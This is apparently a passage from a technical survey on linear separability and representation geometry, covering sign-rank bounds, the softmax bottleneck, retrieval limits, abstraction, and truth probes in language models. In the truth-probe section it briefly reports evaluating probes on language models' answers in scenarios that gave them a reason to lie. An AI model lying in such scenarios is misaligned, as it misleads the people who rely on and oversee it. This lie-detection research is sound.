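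This doesn't contradict the results of Garg and colleagues, because here the representation of several active features is not a sum of one vector per feature. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for a million features and k = 10, the 1985 construction guarantees a margin of less than 10⁻¹²⁶ when all the vectors have length 1, so ordinary rounding error would destroy the separation. But they also prove that order k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a margin of order 1/√k, which is the best possible order in any number of dimensions. The factor of about k² therefore comes from requiring the layer to store every feature along a fixed direction as well as making it readable by linear probes.

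Other tables have a very high sign rank. A parity concept selects some of n input bits and is true when an odd number of the selected bits are 1. There are 2ⁿ inputs and 2ⁿ possible selections, so the table has N = 2ⁿ rows and columns. Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that its sign rank is at least √N = 2^(n/2). For n = 20, a layer therefore needs at least 1,024 dimensions to make all 1,048,576 parities separable. The real requirement could be much higher, but *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) shows that 3^(n/2) dimensions, or 59,049, are enough.

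Forster compares two bounds on the average margin, the average size of u·w over the whole table when all vectors have length 1.

- Suppose d dimensions are enough. A linear change of coordinates, followed by rescaling, can then spread the concept vectors evenly in all directions without changing any signs. The average of (u·w)² is now 1/d for every u. Since u·w lies between −1 and 1, its size is at least its square, so the average margin is at least 1/d.
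- Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the table's columns are perpendicular. This forces the average margin to be at most 1/√N.

Together, these give d ≥ √N.

Any single parity is easy to make separable. If s is the number of ones among the selected bits, then

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …

zigzags between 0 and 1 as s increases, so a layer of at most 20 ReLU units is enough for any parity of 20 bits. The difficulty lies in making a million parities separable in the same few dimensions. This limits how far the result that Marks found for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" could extend. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so if a set of features can occur in every combination, all their XORs can be separable at one layer only if there are at most 24 features.

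Parities are an artificial family of concepts, but simpler combinations can also have a high sign rank. Half-spaces in d dimensions have a sign rank of at most d + 1, but *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) proves that requiring a point to lie in two half-spaces at once increases the sign rank exponentially.

The limit is weaker if the classifiers can make mistakes. Bindua and colleagues allow each concept's hyperplane to misclassify a fixed fraction of inputs, however the inputs are weighted. For parities, the required dimension then grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, although it still grows at least in proportion to n. A layer could therefore be wide enough to make all parities linearly decodable with, say, 99% accuracy, but much too narrow to make them all separable. Allowing errors doesn't reduce the dimension this much for every family of concepts, since a random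 N-by-N table still needs a dimension of order N/log² N.

### The softmax bottleneck

The width of a language model's last hidden layer also limits which next-token probabilities it can produce. Let H contain the last hidden representation for every context, and let W contain one readout vector for every token. The scores form the table HWᵀ, whose rank is at most the width D, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) pointed out that such a model cannot match the true next-token probabilities exactly if their logarithms form a table of much higher rank. They beat the best existing results on two language-modelling benchmarks by mixing several softmax outputs.

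The bottleneck restricts the whole list of probabilities much more than the choice of the top token. Two dimensions are enough for any token to come first, because the readout vectors can lie around a circle, as in the digit classifier with the ten-sided polygon. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are also enough to give the top token very nearly the right probability. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random readout can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

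Some models have tokens that can never get the highest score. If a token's readout vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed all of them. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) found such tokens in 13 of 150 public models, but the tokens were so infrequent that they probably made little difference.

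Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck mainly makes training less efficient. The error signal at the output has one component per token, but the readout passes back only the part that fits into D dimensions. Across five model families, this removed 95% to 99% of the signal's norm. Godey and Artzi also trained eight versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, with readout ranks from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 version matched the final loss of the rank-32 version with a sixteenth of the training data. However, a low-rank readout also restricts which probabilities the model can express, so this comparison can't show which effect matters more.

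They therefore tried a trivial language in which every text repeats one symbol. A model with 576 dimensions learned it less well as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried. A limit on what the readout can express cannot explain this failure, because two dimensions are enough to represent the language. Scarce data might explain part of it, because the total amount of text stayed the same, so each symbol became rarer in larger vocabularies.

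### Embedding-based retrieval

Many search systems represent each document and each query by a single vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. Each query therefore acts as a linear classifier that separates relevant documents from the rest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions such a system needs if every set of k documents out of n is the right answer to some query. All vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. They prove that

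d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The reason is that the queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and only a limited number of them fit into a ball of radius 1 + γ.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, this gives at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The last number is close to the size of the largest embeddings in use, but it is misleading because no number of dimensions is enough for sets of a thousand at this γ. Suppose we split any 2k documents at random into two halves. The query for the first half must give that half a total score at least 2γk higher than the second half's, so the difference between the two halves' summed vectors must be at least 2γk long. But the squared length of this difference, averaged over random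 splits, is at most 4k²/(2k − 1). So γ can't exceed 1/√(2k − 1), which is below 0.1 for any k above 50 and about 0.02 for sets of a thousand.

Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly for pairs of documents, without any text or language model. The largest number of documents for which this worked grew roughly as the cube of the dimension. Extrapolating the curve gave about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They concluded that even ideal embeddings are too small for web search, but the curve depends on the training method. With the polynomial construction, five dimensions are enough for pairs from any number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss function and needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, though the margins were small.

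Weller and colleagues tested real systems on a data set they built called LIMIT, which contains 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents, and together the queries cover almost every possible pair from a set of 46 documents. The best single-vector models had trouble finding even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. When the collection contained only those 46 documents, the models still found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in their top two.

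Too few dimensions cannot be the reason, because the models had between 1,024 and 4,096, while directly optimised vectors solved the 46-document version with 12. Weller and colleagues accept that this points to other weaknesses. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of correct documents in its top ten to no more than 2.8%. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) likewise treats geometric capacity as only an upper limit, since a model may be unable to learn an arrangement of vectors that exists.

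Other methods do much better on LIMIT, partly because its queries use the same words as the documents. BM25, a keyword method, was nearly perfect on the original data, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) tested models that generate a document's identifier instead of comparing vectors. These models were also nearly perfect on LIMIT without training on it, but failed on a harder version with more ambiguous wording.

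### What later layers can still compute

In the small version of LIMIT, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro processed all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together and answered every query correctly. An embedding model, by contrast, has to compress each document into one vector without access to the query. The limits on retrieval apply because the embedding model then scores each document against the query with a single dot product.

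The bounds in this section limit which concepts can be linearly separable at the same layer at once, but they don't limit which concepts the network can compute in later layers. For example, 20 raw bits occupy only 20 dimensions, and no parity of two or more bits is linearly separable there. The bits still determine all 1,048,576 parities, and a later layer can make any one of them separable with at most 20 ReLU units.

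Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with d₂ units applies only d₂ linear probes to the layer before it, so it can't read out more than d₂ features individually, even if many more are separable. Their theorems leave open how several layers could share the work, and how many features a layer could hold if it stored them nonlinearly but the next layer could still read them with linear probes.

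## What makes a representation abstract, and when training produces one

A wide layer can make very many labellings separable, but a hyperplane that separates a concept in familiar situations may fail in a new one. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, give the example of ripe fruit. A probe trained to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones can also work on mangoes if the network represents ripeness the same way for both fruits. Neuroscientists call such a representation abstract. Making more labellings separable can make a representation less abstract.

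### A square and a tetrahedron

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a measurement in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They train a linear classifier for a feature under some conditions, test it under conditions left out of training, and average the accuracy over the possible choices of training conditions. They call this average cross-condition generalisation performance. Ordinary probe accuracy is a weaker test because the held-out inputs come from the same conditions as the training inputs.

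Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all the ways to split the conditions into two equal groups.

Four objects cover every combination of two shapes and two colours. Let s be 1 for triangles and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The objects can be split into two pairs in three ways: by shape, by colour, and by the product sc, which is the XOR of shape and colour apart from the sign. The table shows two ways to represent the objects.

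| Object | Square: (s, c) | Tetrahedron: (s, c, sc) |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue triangle | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

On the square, the step from circle to triangle is (2, 0) for both red and blue objects. A shape classifier trained on red objects therefore works on blue ones, and a colour classifier trained on triangles works on circles. But no line separates the two XOR classes, which group red circles with blue triangles and blue circles with red triangles.

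On the tetrahedron, each of the three splits has its own coordinate, so all three are separable. But the step from circle to triangle is now (2, 0, 2) for red objects and (2, 0, −2) for blue ones, which are perpendicular. A classifier with its boundary midway between the two red objects computes s + sc, which is zero for both blue objects, so it performs at chance on them.

A weaker XOR coordinate gives the advantages of both, and may have done so in Marks's experiment with "Alice" and "not". If the representation is (s, c, εsc), the classifier trained on red objects gives blue ones the score (1 − ε²)s, which has the right sign for any ε between 0 and 1, and the XOR is still separable. Noise makes the compromise harder because ε and 1 − ε² must both stay well above zero.

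If ε is greater than 1, the classifier gets every blue object wrong. Real neurons can show this reversal too. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to tell left from right using the neural activity for a person's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on the activity for the prey the person had chosen to chase, but 0.32 on the activity for the other prey, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

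Three binary features give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the conditions lie at the corners of a cube, every feature transfers perfectly, but only seven of the splits are linearly separable: the three features and four majority votes among them. All 35 are separable if the eight points are in general position in seven dimensions, but then no feature is guaranteed to transfer.

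### Monkeys and digits

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Two sets of rules, or contexts, linked the images to actions and rewards. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials, and nothing on the screen showed which one applied. But once one image had revealed a switch, the monkeys did better than chance on the images they hadn't yet seen in the new context.

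Just before an image appeared, a classifier trained to identify the context in some conditions also worked in new ones, in all three brain areas. After the image appeared, ordinary classifiers could still identify the context from activity in one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but classifiers tested on new conditions performed at chance there. Ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a representation is abstract.

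When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Ordinary accuracy was also lower, by 5 to 7 points on average, but this drop was not significant because the estimates were much noisier. The difference between the two results is therefore only weak evidence that the monkeys relied on the abstract form. The evidence that learning can create this kind of geometry is better. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons' preferences for one context over another were unrelated across two sets of stimuli at first, but positively correlated after learning.

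Bernardi and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear classifier could separate any four digits from the other four almost perfectly. But only for the two splits the network had learned to report did a classifier trained on some digits also work on digits left out of its training. Cross-condition performance can therefore distinguish parity from an arbitrary grouping of digits, which separability alone can't do.

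### Training on several tasks at once

*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) proves that this outcome is the best possible for a class of networks. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to output several binary features at once. Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. At every global minimum of a ReLU network with at least two hidden units per feature, the classes lie at the corners of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

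In the simplest case, the inputs are all perpendicular, so with two features they form a tetrahedron and the XOR of the features is already separable. The best hidden layer turns the tetrahedron into a square, which makes the XOR inseparable. Roughly speaking, an XOR direction would add to the weights without reducing the error. Each hidden unit responds to only one value of one feature, such as odd digits.

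The proof assumes that every combination of features is equally common and that the inputs don't vary more in irrelevant ways than in ways related to the labels. The result can fail if the second assumption is false. The theorem also describes the best weights, which training might not find, although gradient descent did reach this geometry in simulations. Most importantly, the labels are the features themselves, so the theorem explains why networks form abstract representations of the features they were trained to output, but not why they would learn any others.

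Vafidis and colleagues relax this last assumption. Their network must infer a hidden position with D coordinates from a series of noisy observations, which a fixed random network has scrambled. It never receives the position as a label. Its tasks are to classify which side of various lines (or hyperplanes) the position lies on.

For each line, an optimal network outputs the correct probability that the true position is on a given side, and this probability determines how far the estimated position is from the line. If each observation has noise of size σ, the average of t observations is typically off by σ/√t. A probability of 84% means that the estimated position is σ/√t beyond the line, and 50% means that it is on the line. The distances from two lines that aren't parallel determine a point in the plane, and D lines with independent directions are enough in D dimensions. The network must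 therefore encode its best estimate of the position. This argument requires noise, because without it the correct probabilities would all be 0% or 100% and would determine only which side of each line the position is on.

When the output function is S-shaped, the scores fed into it are nearly linear in the estimated position. This is guaranteed only for the scores, and the hidden state that produces them could contain other directions that distort a probe's predictions, as on the tetrahedron. Vafidis and colleagues therefore tested transfer in recurrent networks by training linear decoders to predict the position in three quadrants of the plane and testing them in the fourth. The decoders explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% for decoders trained on all four. Small transformers gave similar results.

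### Depth, activation functions and the course of training

Both theories describe a perfectly trained network. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how abstraction changes during training. They measure it by the cosine α of the angle between the circle-to-triangle steps for red and blue objects, so α is 1 on the square and 0 on the tetrahedron. If ν is the strength of the XOR component relative to shape, or ε² in the example above, then

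α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

Higher α means that a shape probe trained on red objects makes fewer errors on blue ones, as long as other things stay equal.

For a network without activation functions and with L hidden layers, they find that the last hidden layer ends up with

ν = ν_input^(1/(L+1)) · ν_target^(L/(L+1))

If the targets have no XOR component, as when the labels are shape and colour, abstraction is perfect whatever the inputs. Otherwise it depends on the network's depth. Suppose the inputs form a tetrahedron (ν = 1) and the targets have ν = ¼, so α is 0 for the inputs and 0.6 for the targets. In the last hidden layer, α then reaches 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.52 with five, and approaches 0.6 as more layers are added.

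Abstraction can also rise above its final value and then fall. With very small initial weights, α gets close to 1 and stays there for a long time. A probe direction may therefore transfer well at one point in training and less well later, while the network is still improving.

Activation functions tend to reduce abstraction because they mix features. On the square, for example,

ReLU(s + c) = ½(1 + s + c + sc)

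so a single unit contains shape, colour and their XOR in equal parts. The nonlinearity that lets a network compute an XOR thus also makes its features less transferable. Yang and colleagues prove for very wide layers that neither ReLU nor an S-shaped function can raise a positive α.

During training, networks with S-shaped activation functions roughly follow the linear theory, while ReLU networks depend more on the inputs. Yang and colleagues find that even if the targets have no XOR component, a ReLU network reaches α = 1 only if the inputs' XOR component is no stronger than their shape component. Wang and colleagues' condition on the inputs has the same limit, although they derived it differently.

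Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi had already observed this difference and offered an explanation in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (2024). A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that switch it on, so it specialises further in the inputs it already responds to. A tanh unit learns from nearly all inputs and picks up what inputs with the same label have in common. When the task was XOR, neither kind of network developed an abstract representation in its one hidden layer.

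Yang and colleagues assume two binary features, components at right angles, and a readout that is always optimal. These assumptions are strict, but small image classifiers with activation functions and skip connections still behaved as predicted. Their representations became more abstract with depth, and abstraction reached a higher peak when the initial weights were small. Yang and colleagues also tested two open models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 E2B, by removing the activation function from the block just before the measurement. In DINOv3, this preserved or increased the abstraction of shape at every layer. In Gemma, it increased α for all 18 pairs of languages tested, but probes transferred only about one percentage point better on average. These results support the predicted direction of the effect, but the proof doesn't cover GELU, the activation function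 these models use.

### Next-token training and word frequency

Language models don't receive labels for sex or language, so their linear structure needs another explanation. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive it from next-token prediction. In their model, each token corresponds to a list of binary concepts, and a context determines some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty but leaves the person's sex open.

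Let f be the context's representation and g a token's readout vector, so that the token's score is f·g. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is then f·(g_king − g_queen). Suppose that in every context that leaves sex open, the male word is twice as likely as the female one. Then

f·(g_king − g_queen) = f·(g_man − g_woman) = log 2

for all these contexts, so the two differences are equal in every direction along which the contexts vary. This is the parallel structure of the square.

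Real ratios vary with the context, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument. If a context determines the sex, the wrong word should have a probability of zero, which requires an infinite difference between the scores. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the difference vectors, and it turns them all towards the direction that separates male from female contexts with the largest margin. The proof covers only the last layer and a simplified part of the training problem.

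In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines between these vectors were 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, the directions matched only partially. For example, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence was closer to the readout differences for related languages than to those for other concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. So next-token training probably encourages linear structure, but it doesn't guarantee it for any particular concept.

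How often the training text mentions a fact also seems to matter. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and their instrument. They approximated how the model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" with a linear map Ws + b, where s is the model's representation of the musician, and fitted the map on eight examples of the relation. They then used the map to edit s so that the model would name a different instrument, and counted how often it did.

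The success rate varied widely between relations and correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together in the training text. Success was nearly perfect once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, it didn't matter when in training the pairs reached this count. The models also answered questions more accurately about relations whose names occurred together often, so the correlation can't show whether frequency produces linear structure directly or only helps the model learn the fact.

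### Abstract concepts in the ordinary sense

In the technical sense, "abstract" means independent of certain other variables, which the experimenter chooses. The left side of a screen can qualify, although few people would call it an abstract concept. In ordinary use, abstraction often refers to shared structure. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* gives the example of going to a new restaurant and already knowing that the starter comes before the main course and that the bill is for the food. No single direction could represent all of this knowledge, because it concerns an order of events and the roles in it.

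Some relations are still easy for a linear classifier. If size is stored along a direction w, then "x is larger than y" is true when w·x − w·y > 0, which is linear in the two representations taken together. "x and y have the same colour" is harder. With two colours, it is the complement of XOR, so it isn't linearly separable until a hidden layer has computed it. The relation can then have its own direction and may transfer to new objects.

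Concepts that depend on context also differ in whether a linear classifier can detect them. A tall child is shorter than a tall basketball player, but a linear classifier can detect "tall" in both if the network also represents the typical height for each person's group, because it only has to subtract that from the person's height. It can't detect "driving on the correct side" from the side and country alone, because the correct side is left in Britain and right in France. The label reverses with the context, as it did for black and white pieces in the Othello model.

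Rules can define even less regular concepts, such as prime numbers or legal chess moves. A network can compute a rule over several layers or tokens and then store the result along a direction, although Chollet's argument seemed to imply that networks could not handle such concepts. Separability at that point shows that the network has classified the cases, and cross-condition tests show how widely the classification applies. Neither shows that the network can state or explain the rule.

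### Whether people find separable categories easier to learn

Psychologists have asked whether human concepts must be linearly separable. If people judge an object by adding up evidence from its features, or by comparing it with a prototype (an average example), separable categories should be easier to learn. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) reports four experiments, which gave no evidence that separability is a major constraint on category learning.

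Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, point out that the fourth experiment had only 16 people per group and that most never mastered the categories. They repeated it with 270 students and shapes that varied in three binary features. With the features coded as 0 and 1, the separable categories were {110, 101, 011}, whose members have two of the three features, and {100, 010, 001}, whose members have one. The inseparable categories were equivalent to {100, 110, 011} and {010, 001, 101}. Each contains two opposite corners of a cube, so their convex hulls meet at its centre.

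The students did better on the inseparable categories, getting 81% correct during training compared with 75% on the separable ones. Average similarity within and between categories was the same in both versions, but the inseparable categories contained more pairs that differed in only one feature. This favours theories in which people compare an object with remembered examples rather than with a prototype.

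*Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* (Rosedahl and Ashby, 2022) offers another explanation, which is the length of the shortest logical rule. The rule for the first inseparable category, "the first feature without the third, or the second and third without the first", mentions features five times, while the shortest rule for the separable version mentions them eight times. In an older set of categories with rules of equal length, people made errors on 6.5% of trials for the separable categories and on 6.1% and 7.5% for two inseparable ones.

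Other studies have found an advantage for separable categories. *Straight talk about linear separability* (Smith, Murray and Minda, 1997) suggests that separability matters more when categories are distinct and have many members. Rosedahl and Ashby cite two studies of continuously varying stimuli that also found an advantage, but neither matched the categories on everything else that affects difficulty. In their own experiment, 120 students sorted striped discs by the width and angle of the stripes, and separability made no difference once the categories matched on similarity.

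Human learning doesn't seem to generally require categories to be linearly separable in the features of the stimulus. We can't tell from these experiments whether the categories are separable in the brain, because the brain transforms the stimulus first, as a network's hidden layers do. A person who quickly learns an XOR category could still be using a linear readout.

### Concepts as regions of a space

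Gärdenfors and Holmqvist (1994), in *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, place concepts in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as pitch, temperature and weight. They propose that a natural category is a convex region, so anything between two members is also a member. One argument for this uses prototypes. If each object belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, the boundary between prototypes p and q consists of the points where |x − p|² = |x − q|². The |x|² terms cancel, so the boundary is flat and the regions are convex. Subtracting a different constant from each side allows for categories of different sizes, such as ducks and ostriches, and keeps the boundaries flat.

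This account explains how a few examples can be enough to learn a category, and why some members seem more typical than others. It also fits neural networks well. Finite sets of examples from two non-overlapping convex regions are always linearly separable, and a classifier that has undergone neural collapse assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

The main objections concern how concepts combine. The overlap of two convex regions is convex, so "red and square" corresponds to a convex region if "red" and "square" do, but "red or blue" and "not red" usually don't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also objected that prototypes don't combine as meanings do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so we can't infer the prototype of the compound from the prototypes of its parts.

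Sentences are harder to represent, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts in different roles. Suppose each noun contributes one vector for its meaning and another for its role, and the network adds these vectors. Both sentences then have the same sum, dog + man + biter + bitten, so no later layer can tell them apart. This is the same square as before, with noun and role in place of shape and colour. To distinguish the sentences, the representation needs a component for the combination of noun and role, which is the XOR coordinate of the tetrahedron.

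If this component is too strong, a classifier for "dog" trained on sentences where the dog bites will fail on sentences where the dog is bitten. A weaker component can let the classifier transfer while keeping the sentences distinct, as it did for the coloured shapes. So the objection rules out a representation that only adds up independent features, but it doesn't show that vectors cannot represent structured thoughts. Regions remain a plausible account of concepts such as "red" and "ripe", but the meaning of a sentence also depends on how its concepts are combined.

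## Evidence that language models separate true from false statements

Whether a sentence is true depends on how its parts combine. Adding "not" makes "Paris is in France" false, but it makes "Paris is in Japan" true. A direction that separates true statements from false ones must therefore reflect more than which words a sentence contains. Since 2022, researchers have found such directions in many language models, along with many conditions under which the directions fail.

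Most of these experiments use short factual statements that people have labelled true or false. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one.

### The first truth probes

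In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of texts of which exactly one is true, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". It subtracts the average representation from the "yes" texts and from the "no" texts separately, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe whose outputs p₁ and p₂ for the two texts minimise

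(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out the useless solution of ½ for both. Across six models and ten question-answering data sets, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. But any property that differs between the two texts of each pair can give the formula a low value, so a low value doesn't show that the probe has found truth.

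In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements labeled true or false on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict the labels from the representations of the model OPT 6.7B. Probes trained on five topics also worked on the sixth.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and then added "not" to the test statements. Probes trained on other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones, where guessing would score about 50%. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from one other topic, raised accuracy on negations to 53–63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded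 that the original probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

### Curated statements and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suspected that messy data had caused some of the confusion. They used templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also included negations and statements combined with "and" or "or". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

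To find where the model represents truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it continue with TRUE or FALSE. They then copied in single representations from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. The copies that changed the answer were at the city's name, the end of the statement (mainly its full stop), and the very end of the prompt. Based on this result, they trained their probes at the end of the statement.

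In the two larger models, the probes were often accurate on material very different from their training data. Probes trained only on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The smallest model's representations of number comparisons clustered instead by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty".

Marks and Tegmark then shifted the model's representations of Spanish translations along directions they had learned from other data. The table shows how far this moved the model's answers. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as false ones. "Likely text" is a control that uses nonfactual text ending in a very probable or an improbable word.

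| Training data and method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely text, mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference usually had more effect than logistic regression, although both classified the translations about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best probe was not the best steering direction.

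The last row is weak evidence that these directions represent truth. For the affirmative Spanish translations, the correlation between being true and being probable text is 0.95, so an intervention on them can hardly distinguish the two. The classification results are better evidence. For negated statements the correlation is negative, −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on likely text scored below chance on negated statements like these, so the truth probes that worked on them must have used something other than probability.

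### How a probe inverts under negation

A small example shows how a probe can be perfect on affirmative statements and always wrong on negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one with "not". Suppose the representation is

h = (τ, sτp)

where s is the strength of the second coordinate. With s = 2, a probe trained on the two affirmative statements below computes h₁ + 2h₂.

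| Statement | h₁ = τ | h₂ = 2τp | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 3 |

As with the shape classifier on blue objects, the score for negated statements is (1 − s²)τ, so the probe cannot tell true negated statements from false ones if s equals 1, and it labels them backwards if s is above 1. A mean-difference probe trained on all four statements points along the first coordinate and classifies every statement correctly.

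The second coordinate is positive whenever the sentence mentions both Paris and France, with or without "not". A model could therefore compute it from the association between the two names, before processing the negation.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in *Truth is Universal* that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in several models, including LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. The subspace contains a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one. Affirmative statements separate along one combination of the two, and negated statements along another. A classifier based on this finding correctly classified 94% of the model's answers in 52 scenarios that gave a reason to lie. A summary of the paper gives 95% for this classifier, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

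*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in small language models, a direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negations, so it ranked the false negation above the true one in 92% of pairs. A general direction had an AUROC of 0.954.

### Layers and model size

The two-dimensional arrangement changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC close to 0 on negations. They began to work on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

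Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. In the example above, the ratio of these shares would be s², so s² is about 3.8 and the probe should invert, as it did. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one. The two-dimensional subspace therefore seems to be a stage in the computation at which the model has partly computed the effect of "not". Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right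 angles in later layers and finally aligned.

Probes also generalize better to negated statements in larger and newer models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
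|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

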